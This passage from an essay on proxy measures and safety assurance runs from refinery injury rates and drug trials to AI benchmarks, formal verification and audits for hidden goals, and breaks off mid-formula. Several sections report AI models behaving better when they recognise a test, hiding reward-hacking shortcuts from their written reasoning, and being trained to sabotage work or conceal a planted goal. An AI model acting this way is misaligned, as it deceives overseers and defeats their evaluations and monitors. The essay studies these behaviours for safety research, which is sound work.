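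BP had other evidence that the refinery was dangerous. Between 2002 and 2004, the number of leaks and similar releases there rose from 399 to 607 a year. Consultants who surveyed the workforce in late 2004 found "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". A business plan dated eight days before the explosion included a warning that the refinery would probably "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". Three people had died there in 2004, but BP's formula for the injury rate counted a death the same as any other injury. According to the Board, BP executives considered intervening further but didn't, because injury rates had improved.

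The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007) examined all five of BP's American refineries and concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign of acceptable process safety, which helped create "a false sense of confidence". It also noted that other companies used injury rates in the same way. The federal workplace safety agency did too, to some extent. The Board found that the agency had concentrated on inspecting sites with high injury rates, which left less attention for rare catastrophes. After the explosion, the agency found 301 willful violations at the refinery.

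This is a clear case of false assurance, but the danger was not really unmeasured, because BP was counting leaks and paying little attention to the count. The Board therefore wanted companies to measure more, including near misses and whether they finish equipment inspections on time. Performance on such measures can fall when nobody rewards it. In 2002, the refinery completed 95% of its process-safety tasks on schedule. BP dropped this figure from its bonus formula in 2003, and by 2004 it had fallen to 79%. Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board marks 20th anniversary of Texas City refinery explosion* reports that the Board has since seen significant safety improvements at chemical facilities, including in trailer placement.

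### When a good score is evidence

BP could still have learned something about the risk of explosions from a low injury rate if careless management causes both kinds of accident. Suppose that 10% of refineries are close to disaster and 80% of the others have a low injury rate. How much a low rate should reassure us then depends on how many of the dangerous refineries also have one.

| Dangerous refineries with a low injury rate | Chance that a refinery with a low rate is dangerous |
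|---|---|
| 40% | 5% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% |

If careless managers usually have high injury rates as well, a low rate halves our estimate of the chance of disaster. If injuries and disasters are unrelated, a low rate is no evidence either way, however accurately the company measures it. A low rate even raises our estimate slightly if dangerous refineries are more likely to have one, perhaps because their managers cut injuries with money they should have spent on maintenance.

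These numbers are invented, and estimating the real ones would take records from many refineries, including some that exploded. Medical researchers are in a better position because they can give a treatment to half of a large group of patients, measure how it changes a proxy, and then count how many patients die.

### Irregular heartbeats and viral load

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely than other survivors to die suddenly, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether this saved lives. Investigators first tried the drugs on each patient, and only those whose extra beats decreased entered the main comparison, so this proxy for risk had already improved in everyone they compared.

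Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who then received encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who received a placebo (3.5%). The extra beats seem to have been mostly a sign of heart damage, and suppressing them didn't repair it. The drugs also slowed electrical signals in the heart, which can set off a fatal rhythm in damaged tissue.

Viral load, the amount of HIV in a patient's blood, has been a much better proxy. Like extra heartbeats, it predicted which patients would become seriously ill. But treatments that lowered it also delayed illness and death, and American regulators came to accept it as a basis for approving drugs. HIV makes people ill by destroying their immune cells, and the drugs stop the virus from reproducing. A drug that lowers viral load therefore removes the cause of the disease.

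A second HIV proxy shows that a measure can predict the benefit of one treatment but not another. Doctors also count a patient's CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. Antiviral drugs raise the count by suppressing the virus, and patients do better. Interleukin-2, a protein that stimulates the immune system, raises it more directly. Two trials published in 2009, with more than 5,000 patients in total, added interleukin-2 to antiviral treatment. CD4 counts rose, but patients had no fewer serious illnesses or deaths.

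We can write the effect of a treatment as

change in outcome = *b* × (change in proxy) + *d*

where *b* is how much the outcome improves when this treatment improves the proxy by one unit, and *d* is everything the treatment does by other routes. In CAST, *b* was apparently close to zero and *d* was harmful. For most antiviral drugs, *b* is large and *d* is small by comparison. In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict standard for proxies in medical trials, under which the proxy has to capture the treatment's whole effect on the outcome. In this formula, that means *d* is zero.

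Even viral load doesn't fully meet that standard, because a proxy can be an excellent guide to the danger it was chosen for without providing any information about a different one. The antiviral drug stavudine suppressed HIV well, but it also caused nerve damage and disfiguring fat loss, and in 2009 the World Health Organization recommended phasing it out. Doctors couldn't have discovered those harms by measuring viral load, so they had to look for them separately.

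CAST also shows why a correlation isn't enough. Extra heartbeats did predict death among patients who hadn't been treated for them. They stopped being a useful predictor once doctors began suppressing them with drugs, because the drugs could reduce the extra beats without making the heart any healthier.

### Optimizing part of what people want

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens if a machine keeps improving an incomplete score for as long as it can. In their model, the state of the world is a list of attributes, and people want more of each. Limited resources prevent them from having as much as they like of everything. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest level it can reach. The machine's score depends on only some of the attributes.

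Their first theorem is that if the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the score will be at its lowest possible value. If one of these attributes were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little without lowering the score, then use the freed resources to increase a scored attribute. That would raise the score, so the state would not be final.

For example, suppose two attributes share 10 units, and the value to people is the sum of the square roots of the two amounts. Only the first attribute counts toward the score.

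| Scored attribute | Missing attribute | Value to people |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.24 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

The value rises only until the units are evenly split. It then falls, and once the scored attribute passes 8, people are worse off than at the start. Someone watching only the score would miss this decline, because the score rises with every row.

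The early gain occurs because, at the start, an extra unit of the scored attribute is worth about twice as much as an extra unit of the other. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the score covers the attributes that currently matter most per unit of resources, small improvements in it make people better off. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't waste anything. Otherwise it could destroy a lot of an unscored attribute for a tiny gain in a scored one.

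### What the theorem needs

In the square-root example, the value never falls below 3.16. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem, which concerns unlimited losses, needs two further conditions. The first, *compactness*, roughly means that pushing the world far enough in any direction either takes more resources than are available or makes the value lower than any level we choose. The second is that at least one attribute missing from the score has a low enough minimum. If both hold, optimizing the score eventually pushes the value below any level we choose.

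The square-root example can't illustrate this because its attributes stop at zero. Suppose instead that the two attributes, *x* and *y*, can go negative, representing damage. They still add up to 10, and the value is now −(e⁻ˣ + e⁻ʸ). An even split gives a value of about −0.01. If the attribute missing from the score can fall to −5, the machine will push it there and the value will be about −148. If it can fall to −10, the value will be about −22,000. The score covers the same attribute in both cases, so the size of the disaster depends on how far the missing one can fall.

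In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee any harm when the floors are high. In one of Neth's examples, people value happiness and beauty equally, but a machine maximizes happiness alone, producing 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. Although compactness holds in both cases, this is a loss for people who started with 3 units of each and a small gain for people who started with 2 of each.

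It is also too strong, because it rules out any measure of value with a lowest possible level. Neth points out that optimizing a proxy can clearly do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth proposes a simpler condition called *Actual Balance*. It holds if some attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor today, and if letting that attribute fall to its floor would leave people worse off than they are now, whatever they gained elsewhere. When the condition holds, optimizing the proxy eventually makes things worse than they were at the start. The square-root example meets this condition when it starts from 2 and 8. It doesn't if people start with 1 unit of each attribute and leave the other 8 unused, because the value starts at 2 and putting all 10 units into the scored attribute raises it to 3.16.

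A company that was doing almost nothing about safety may well become safer by pursuing a narrow score, though it could do better still by dividing its effort. A company that already gives serious attention to unscored dangers has more to lose. Critics can't use the theorem to determine which kind of company they are dealing with. The theorem also assumes that everything competes for the same resources. In Holmström and Milgrom's two-task model, whether bonuses did harm depended on whether the tasks competed in this way.

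Neth adds that these results concern the long run and don't establish how soon the harm will begin. People rarely pursue one fixed measure to the end, and a regulator can replace a test that has stopped being useful. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend a similar approach and prove that regularly updating the score can keep making people better off. But choosing the right update requires knowing how much each attribute currently matters, and Neth objects that anyone who could measure that would hardly need a proxy.

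Neth more modestly suggests that we stop optimizing when things start to get worse. We would need to judge only whether life is generally improving, though even that can be hard when harm takes time to appear. The machine would also have to let people switch it off, which someone worried about loss of control can't take for granted.

### Safety scores that track general ability

The theorem assumes that people want the scored attributes for their own sake, but a safety benchmark may measure something else. Hendrycks argued in 2022 that safety scores should improve more than they would from general progress alone, and he later helped check how many of them meet that standard. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models with higher safety scores were simply more capable.

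Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as math problems and medical questions. They put the scores on a common scale and found the weighted combination that varied most among the models, which statisticians call the first principal component. It accounted for about 71% of the variation in the scores, and they used it as each model's capability score. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the correlation between the capability ranking and each safety ranking, which is 1 if the order is identical and −1 if it is reversed.

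| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Answers questions about long passages | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human Jailbreaks | Resists prompts written to get around safety training | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the user's opinion | −0.67 |
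| WMDP biosecurity | Knows less that could help with biological weapons | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. A company could therefore raise its scores on them by training a larger model and present the result as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*. The larger model would probably do worse on the last two benchmarks in the table.

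The figures also show that a good score on one benchmark can be bad news about another. If two rankings correlate with capability at 0.82 and −0.88, their correlation with each other has to be about −0.44 or lower. So the models that were better at recognizing moral considerations tended to know more that could help with biological weapons. Both come from greater general ability; one doesn't cause the other. But a customer who took the ETHICS score alone as a sign of overall safety would have been more wrong than one who ignored it.

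A low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good, because random numbers would have a low correlation too. A property can also be important even when its correlation is high. If better models really are more truthful, people benefit, and researchers can move on to problems that won't improve by themselves. The study's models are also from 2024 or earlier, and the correlations may be quite different for the much more capable models that companies sell now.

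Newer evidence points to a more basic weakness in some tests, which don't measure what they're named for. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a study that found badly designed tasks in 7 of 10 popular benchmarks for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves). In one case, an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Anyone who repeated that test with the same idle agent could presumably get the same result, so the score is reproducible, but it is very weak evidence that an agent can book flights.

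Caban also surveyed 55 papers on agent evaluation and found that 26 didn't report how much their graders agreed beyond chance. Even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the conversations being graded were realistic, because many benchmarks use another model to play the customer, and that model may not behave like real customers. In one study, changing the simulated customer shifted an agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

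These errors may compound. If an evaluation keeps 70% of the information it should carry when somebody designs the tasks, 80% of that when a model simulates the users, and 75% of what remains when somebody grades the answers, it ends up with 42%. Caban offers this as a rule of thumb, not a theorem, and he couldn't estimate the grading figure for any of the benchmark setups he examined. The 42% is therefore best read as an illustration of how a test can be much worse than any of its parts.

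### When the model recognizes the test

These tests all have fixed flaws that someone could find by inspecting them. But even a well-designed test can be misleading if the model recognizes it as a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, had a misalignment rate of 0% on standard tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with recognizing a test, the rate rose to about 8%.

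Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognizes a test and misbehaves 8% of the time when it doesn't. To keep its measured rate below 0.5%, it would have to recognize about 94% of the tests. If it recognized all of them, it would score the same as a model that never misbehaves. This case corresponds to the middle row of the refinery table, where safe and dangerous sites are equally likely to have a low injury rate, so the rate doesn't help tell them apart.

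The 8% doesn't estimate how often Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave in ordinary use, because misalignment tests generally put models in situations designed to tempt them, which most users would rarely create. Interfering with a model's internal activity can also change its behavior in ways unrelated to its awareness of being tested. But the researchers may not have suppressed all of that awareness, so the true figure for the test situations could be higher.

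The result does show that the original 0% depended partly on something other than good intentions. It also gives some support to people who want more work on measurable properties, because researchers discovered the problem, which the first tests had not revealed, by running them again under a different condition.

### A penalty that hid the evidence

Training can also improve a score by removing the evidence it depends on. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which Google meant to penalize a model for taking shortcuts but accidentally applied the penalty to its written reasoning as well. The number of shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%, so the fall did not show that the model had stopped taking shortcuts.

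Someone who judged the model only by its reasoning would have seen a large improvement. This is close to Karnofsky's Lance Armstrong problem. It also resembles what happened in CAST, because the penalty changed the visible sign of a problem without necessarily fixing the problem.

Training rewarded reasoning that didn't mention shortcuts, so the model could earn the reward by leaving out the mention, whether or not it stopped taking the shortcut. It need not have intended to deceive Google. This was an accidental result from a single training run, so we can't infer from it how large the effect would be elsewhere. Google treats the result as an example of why it doesn't penalize what its models write in their reasoning.

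That policy keeps one source of evidence out of the score, so that it can still show when the score has become misleading. BP had such a source in its count of leaks, and CAST's investigators had one in their count of deaths. Google must have had some way to identify shortcuts that the model didn't admit to, or it couldn't have reported the 36.4%. Such shortcuts are much easier to identify when inspecting the finished work reveals a skipped step. If a model were waiting for a chance to escape human control, its finished work might look good until that chance came.

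## Do verified parts make a safe whole?

Mathematical proof is the strictest way to check a property of a system, because it covers every case that fits its assumptions, including those nobody thought of. A test covers only the cases somebody tried, so a system can pass it and still behave badly afterward.

### What a proof covers

*Formal verification* means proving mathematically that a system meets its *specification*, an exact statement of the required behavior that someone has to write first. The proof also needs a model of the system's surroundings, which states assumptions such as how the hardware works. It shows that the system will meet the specification if the surroundings match the model.

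A specification for a program that sorts numbers from smallest to largest might require each number in the result to be at least as large as the one before it. But a program that always returns an empty list also meets that specification, so it must also require the result to contain exactly the same numbers as the original list. A proof that the program meets both requirements can cover every possible list, whereas a tester could try only some. The proof still assumes that the computer's memory works and that the *compiler*, which turns the code into machine instructions, translates it correctly.

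Finding a proof can take experts years, but a computer can check one much more easily. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a checker can be just a few hundred lines of code. People who trust the checker don't need to understand the proof or trust whoever wrote it.

### A compiler with a proof

Compilers have bugs too. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues built a tool that generates random, valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had made a mistake. Over three years, they reported more than 325 new bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

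One of the 11 was CompCert, whose developers had proved that its core translates programs correctly. Yang and colleagues found six bugs that produced wrong code, all in its front end, which the proof didn't cover. They also found that CompCert's model of one processor left out a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, though the next program in the chain caught the resulting errors. They found no wrong translations in the verified core after a search that used about six years of processor time. Of the 79 bugs they reported in GCC, a widely used compiler without such a proof, 49 were in the corresponding part.

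CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to some of the code where the researchers had found bugs. One of them, John Regehr, later tested CompCert again and noted that confidence in it still depends on whether its formal definitions of C and the processor are right.

### Bugs at the edge of the proof

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, studied three systems with formal proofs of correctness. In these systems, several computers keep a shared record consistent even if messages go missing or a machine fails. The rules the computers follow, called a protocol, are notoriously hard to program correctly. The researchers looked for protocol bugs for more than eight months and found none. They counted 12 in a year of bug reports for four systems without such proofs.

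They did find 16 bugs outside the verified protocols:

| Location | Bugs | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified program to the network and disk | 11 | A server assumed that a request would always arrive in one piece, and crashed when it didn't |
| Verification tools | 3 | After one component crashed, a tool reported that any program had passed, even one containing a false statement |
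| Specifications and checks | 2 | A check repeated a condition that had to be true by that point, so it could never fail |

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the pattern to redundancy. A programmer's mistake in verified code survives only if the specification or the tools contain a matching mistake that hides it, whereas a single mistake in the connecting code is enough to cause a bug. The connecting code is often only a few hundred lines long, so it would be easy to overlook next to tens of thousands of lines of program and proof.

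These were three research prototypes, and the researchers warn against comparing the prototypes' total bug counts with those of large commercial systems. Still, as with CompCert, proofs nearly eliminated the errors they covered, and the remaining errors occurred where the proofs relied on something unproved.

### Two sound proofs and a flaw in Wi-Fi

WPA2, the standard that protects most Wi-Fi connections, also had security proofs. In 2005, researchers proved that its *handshake*, in which a device and a router agree on an encryption key, keeps the key secret. *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017), a blog post by the cryptographer Matthew Green, describes separate proofs that the encryption is secure if the device never reuses certain numbers, called nonces, with the same key.

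*Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed that attackers could read protected traffic anyway. Neither proof contained an error. The handshake proof didn't model when a device installs the agreed key, so it didn't rule out reinstalling the same key, which reset the nonces. The encryption proof relied on a condition that nobody had proved the handshake would preserve.

*Formal Methods and the KRACK Vulnerability*, by the formal verification company Galois, defends the original proofs. They showed that one area was free of certain problems, so anyone looking for flaws could concentrate on the rest. But Galois admits that researchers are tempted to announce that they have "proved this protocol secure" when they have proved something narrower. That claim can give readers a particularly persuasive false assurance, and they may stop looking for flaws.

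Repairing WPA2 took several attempts. In 2018, Vanhoef and Piessens found ways around both their own suggested fix and the slightly different one the standards body had adopted. Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, then built the first model detailed enough to reveal the flaw, and proved that certain later fixes prevent it. They had to include features that look irrelevant to security, such as a power-saving mode. The standard is more than 3,000 pages long, but by then they knew from other people's discoveries which parts to include. Formal verification worked well for confirming that a known flaw was gone, but it hadn't helped anyone in 2005 work out what to put in the model.

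### Chains and barriers

If a guarantee rests on ten assumptions, each 95% likely to be true and independent of the others, it holds with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. A long argument can therefore be weak even if every step looks strong. Adding independent safeguards has the opposite effect. Three that each stop 90% of failures together let through only one in a thousand, which is why computer security combines them.

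Both results depend on independence, but in opposite ways:

| | Failures never coincide | Failures are independent | Failures always coincide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that all ten assumptions hold | 50% | 60% | 95% |
| Share of failures that get past all three barriers | 0% | 0.1% | 10% |

If the ten assumptions tend to fail together, their failures are concentrated in fewer cases, so the guarantee is more likely to hold than the simple calculation suggests. The three barriers, however, protect much less if they tend to fail together.

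If an assumption is false, the proof no longer applies, but the system may still behave well, so the 60% isn't the chance that the system is safe. WPA2, for example, went more than a decade without a known attack on the handshake. A false assumption matters more when someone is looking for it.

Both arrangements occur in AI safety. A claim such as "this system can't send data outside the company" is a chain, because it depends on the specification, the network model, the hardware and the verification tools all being right. A company that trains a model to behave well, monitors its work and limits its permissions has three barriers, each with its own chain of assumptions.

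We have little reason to expect those barriers to fail independently. A model that can detect when it is being tested may also be able to detect what a monitor looks for. The monitor may be a similar model with similar blind spots. And if someone steals a copy of the model and runs it elsewhere, the company's monitoring and permissions no longer apply.

Even a small shared weakness can let through many more failures. Suppose each of the three barriers still stops 90% of failures overall, but one failure in a hundred is of a kind that defeats all three. Then about 1.07% get through, 11 times as many as with independent barriers. Adding a fourth barrier with the same weakness reduces this only to about 1.01%. It would be more useful to look for what the barriers have in common than to add more of them.

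There is evidence that people who work separately make the same mistakes. In an experiment published in 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same program and found that the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Yang and colleagues contrast this result with their own work, in which no two unrelated compilers gave the same wrong output. They suspect this is because compilers represent programs internally in very different ways.

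Barriers are more likely to fail separately if they work differently, which is a good reason to include a verified one. A verified lock on a model's network access doesn't depend on the model's goals or on whether the model detects a test. The lock can still fail, but probably for different reasons than a monitor that reads the model's output.

### Leveson's objection

Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raises a broader objection in her 2011 book *Engineering a Safer World*. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as designed.

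One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost in 1999. Investigators concluded that unfolding its legs had probably produced a brief signal that the software treated as touchdown, so the engines shut off while the lander was still about 40 meters up. Engineers knew that the legs could produce such signals, but the software requirements didn't mention them. Engineers could have proved that the software met its requirements, and the lander would still have crashed.

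The same thing could happen with AI. A verified permission system might give a model only the access that a member of staff has approved. But if the staff are busy and the model's requests usually look reasonable, they may approve everything. The system would still meet its specification, even though the company had lost control of what its model could do.

Leveson wants engineers to start with the accidents they need to prevent, then work out what each part of the system has to do, including the people and organizations that run it. Engineers can still use proofs, but they decide what is worth proving by analyzing the whole system. Dalrymple and colleagues partly agree, noting that engineers can sometimes specify safety for a whole system even if they can't specify it for a part. For example, nobody can say exactly what makes an image a picture of a pedestrian, but it is much easier to say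 that a car must not hit a pedestrian.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend formal verification from software to AI systems that act in the world. Their family of approaches, *Guaranteed Safe AI*, has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* describes which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* checks the AI's actions against both before they take effect. The guarantee can be a proof that harm is impossible according to the model, or an upper limit on the probability of harm.

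They see this as necessary because no amount of testing can rule out that a system recognizes tests and behaves differently during them. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A verifier checks only what the AI proposes to do, so it doesn't need to determine the AI's motives or how it works. If this worked, it would offer some protection against loss of control without anyone first having to measure a model's tendency to seek control.

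Verification might even stop an AI from hiding something harmful in a solution that passes. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a later defense of the approach, suggests also requiring a proof that the solution is the only one. The AI could then only provide that solution or refuse, so it would have almost no room to choose an answer that served another purpose.

The world model is the obvious weak point. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if it has a probability of up to ε of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe over *n* steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that minimum is 99% for 10 steps but only 37% for 1,000. They therefore suggest approving the AI's plans for short periods, comparing the world model's predictions with what happens, and handing control to a simpler backup system if the two diverge.

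This arrangement also makes the verifier's task easier. The verifier only has to prove that for the next few steps the backup could still bring everything to a safe state, not that the AI will act safely forever. This is a sensible way to run a power plant, but it helps less if the harm is irreversible or develops too slowly for anyone to notice the divergence.

### What the critics dispute

Andrew Dickson, in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that proofs are about symbols, not the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but they proved only that it was free of certain internal faults. About half of Mars missions have failed, and Dickson cites an analysis that attributes roughly 20% of the risk to software. Perfect software would therefore have reduced the failure rate from about 50% to about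 40%.

Dickson doubts that anyone can build good enough models of the most worrying threats. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, we might have to simulate years of its effects on a human body. In 2022, researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell.

The defenders answer that a model can be true without being precise. A model that only sets an upper limit of 50 degrees on a temperature can support a safety proof without predicting the exact temperature. They would screen DNA the same way, rejecting any sequence for a virus that might be able to enter human cells. This would block some useful gene therapies, but it would avoid the need to simulate a whole body.

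This answers Dickson's claim that the task requires a complete simulation. But it makes the problem manageable by narrowing the specification, which leaves out more kinds of harm. For example, a test for viruses wouldn't cover a case Dickson mentions, in which somebody inserts a harmful sequence directly into human cells.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a maintainer of a popular software-testing tool, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that the proposal moves the problem without solving it, because somebody still has to show that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong and why we think it won't.

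Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety strategy relies on beliefs about the world, and that they at least write theirs down where outsiders can challenge them. This is an advantage for regulators, who otherwise have to rely on a company's judgment. They also argue that if an AI can reliably carry out complicated plans to harm people, then an accurate enough model of the world must be possible. That doesn't seem to follow, because an attacker needs to understand only one route to the harm, while the world model has to cover every route that matters.

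The two sides are closer than the titles suggest. Hatfield-Dodds wants formal verification to be one of a variety of approaches, and so do Dalrymple and colleagues. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* concedes that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended for anyone to specify what is safe to say. It recommends the approach for well-understood domains such as electrical grids and supply chains. The proposal therefore doesn't cover a chatbot that gradually makes its users dependent on it, or most other harms that work by persuading people.

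### When proofs become cheap

The main practical objection to formal verification used to be the cost of writing proofs, but that has changed quickly. The defenders' reply to their critics cites a rise from 26% to 63% in a year on miniF2F, a benchmark of formal mathematics problems, as a sign of rapid progress. By late 2026, AI systems could cheaply write machine-checked proofs of major theorems. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote such a proof, as long as the checker is sound and the theorem means what people think it means.

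Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a program based on these ideas, has changed its plans. In an interview published by ARIA (2025), the program's leadership described calling off one funding selection and widening its mathematical tools beyond the control of physical systems to software, hardware and groups of AI agents. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the program has concentrated on those tools and on cybersecurity since May 2026 because of the rapid advance of AI. A funding call includes the question of which security-critical systems people can now verify.

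Insecure software is a serious danger, although a critic could say that the program has moved toward software because it is easiest to specify and model. AI models have already broken into other companies' systems. Verified software would make that harder, both for a model acting on its own and for a criminal using one, but it would not stop a model from persuading an employee to let it in.

Making proofs easier to produce should also let engineers verify more of the connecting code, where Fonseca and colleagues found most of the bugs. It helps much less with deciding what to prove. Dickson expected AI to be good at proving theorems and thought the harder work came earlier, in modeling and specification. The defenders expect AI to help there too, for example by finding surprising cases that a draft specification would allow, while people make the final decisions.

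*Finding bugs in Raft implementations*, a 2026 post by the software-testing company Antithesis, gives some reason for caution. Raft, a protocol of the kind that Fonseca and colleagues studied, has a formal specification. Antithesis still found bugs in programs based on that specification, though the company thinks programmers would have made vastly more mistakes without one. It adds that such specifications are rarely complete, and that code is only as good as the assumptions of the person or language model that writes it.

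Using AI for everything could also weaken the redundancy that makes proofs valuable. If one model writes the program, the specification and the proof, the same misunderstanding of the task may appear in all three. The proof would then show only that the program meets a mistaken specification. A model rewarded for finishing proofs might also learn to write specifications that are easy to satisfy, like the check that could never fail. Having different people or models write the program and the specification should help, though Knight and Leveson's experiment suggests that their mistakes still won't be independent.

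People can test a specification too. Fonseca and colleagues wrote a tool that deliberately damages a verified program and then runs the proof again. In one system, the tool disabled the code that stops the program from carrying out a repeated request twice, and the proof still succeeded because the specification had never required that protection. The developers said they already knew this and didn't consider it a bug, but the researchers thought most users would expect the protection. The tool exposed this gap by disabling existing code, so it couldn't have found it if neither the program nor the specification had dealt with repeated requests.

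## Can the unmeasured dangers be made measurable?

Tests and proofs work only on dangers that somebody has described precisely. If researchers can make vague dangers precise quickly enough, favoring checkable properties does little lasting harm, because a danger neglected today will have a test in a few years. Hidden goals are an encouraging example.

### Searching for a planted goal

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model a secret goal and asked other researchers to find it. Companies often train models with a *reward model*, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Marks and colleagues trained their model on invented documents about 52 errors in reward models, such as a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained it to exploit those errors and hide that it was doing so.

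Four teams investigated the model without knowing its goal. The three that could examine its internal activity and training data found the goal. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and failed to find it.

People can play this game only once, because afterward they know the answer. Anthropic therefore gave it to AI agents in *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*. A single agent found the goal 13% of the time, and often failed because it fixated on an early guess. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the success rate to 42%.

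Since agents can start fresh each time, researchers can also measure how much a tool helps. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, such as secret loyalty to a country. An agent that could only chat with a model identified the behavior in 35.5% of runs, even with ten guesses per run. The best tool raised the rate to 58% by having another model write varied openings for the suspect model to continue as plain text. But it helped much less with models that had learned their behavior from demonstrations instead of written descriptions. When those models also had stronger training against confessing, most of the benefit disappeared.

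These rates determine how much a clean audit lowers the chance of a hidden goal. Suppose 10% of models have a hidden goal, and an audit finds 58% of those goals and never raises a false alarm. A model that passes still has a 4.5% chance of having a hidden goal. If the audit finds only 13%, the chance is 8.8%, barely below the original 10%.

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to a company's real audits. They trained three models to sabotage work at Anthropic and mixed them with two harmless ones. An agent held about 2,100 test conversations, and a researcher then had two hours to review the results. The researcher sorted all five models correctly, but the agent's own report and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

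The evidence against the other two models was in individual conversations, and averaging had hidden it. If ten conversations out of 2,100 score 10 for misbehavior instead of 2, the average rises by less than 0.04. A company that published only the average would have missed that two models sometimes stated an intention to do harm.

Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, and such training can make questioning a model much less effective. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, rebuilt the model with the secret goal. One questioning trick had drawn relevant information from the original model in 11.4% of attempts, but it almost never worked on the rebuilt one after they trained it to conceal its goal.

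All these audits use planted faults, which may be easier to find than accidental ones. But auditors can now estimate how often a method misses the faults that researchers know how to plant.

### Dai's list

Wei Dai wants decision makers to wait because of problems they don't yet see, and he has spent years trying to explain such problems. His list, *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize*, gives a rough idea of how often they become visible.

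Some of the unmeasured dangers are now measurable. One is AI systems manipulating people, which the EU code requires companies to assess. Another is the difficulty of winning an AI race while taking safety seriously. Company leaders now discuss this openly, and more than a thousand employees of AI companies have signed a statement about the competitive pressure. Dai's posts may have had little to do with either change.

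Other entries on the list remain obscure. Dai worries that human morality is often a product of competition for status, so an AI that faithfully served people's moral views could produce frightening results, and that AI could give people enough power, for instance over a future space colony, to corrupt their values. He thinks most decision makers still don't see why it matters whether AI systems are good at philosophy. He finds it hard to look at the whole list without feeling "some hopelessness".

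The entries that became visible mostly concern things people can already observe. Researchers can test whether a model persuades someone, and anyone can watch companies race. The obscure entries concern what people ought to value, or how they would behave in circumstances that don't exist yet. One reader suggested that a problem probably won't cause a catastrophe if, after years of trying, nobody can explain how it would. The lack of an explanation is some evidence for that, but explanations are also harder to give when the technology doesn't exist yet.

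These problems have become visible, but some are still harder to measure than others. Researchers can run a randomized trial of persuasion, but nobody has a reproducible score for how much racing weakens a company's judgment. Dai's remaining hope is that future AI advisers will understand the obscure problems and explain them to leaders, which depends on AI becoming good at work that nobody can score.

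### What agents can and can't yet do

Two studies from August 2026 suggest that AI agents are much better at work that people can score. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave agents ten well-defined failures, including deception and sycophancy, to reduce in small models. For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a single processor.

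The agents' score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement they achieved:

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

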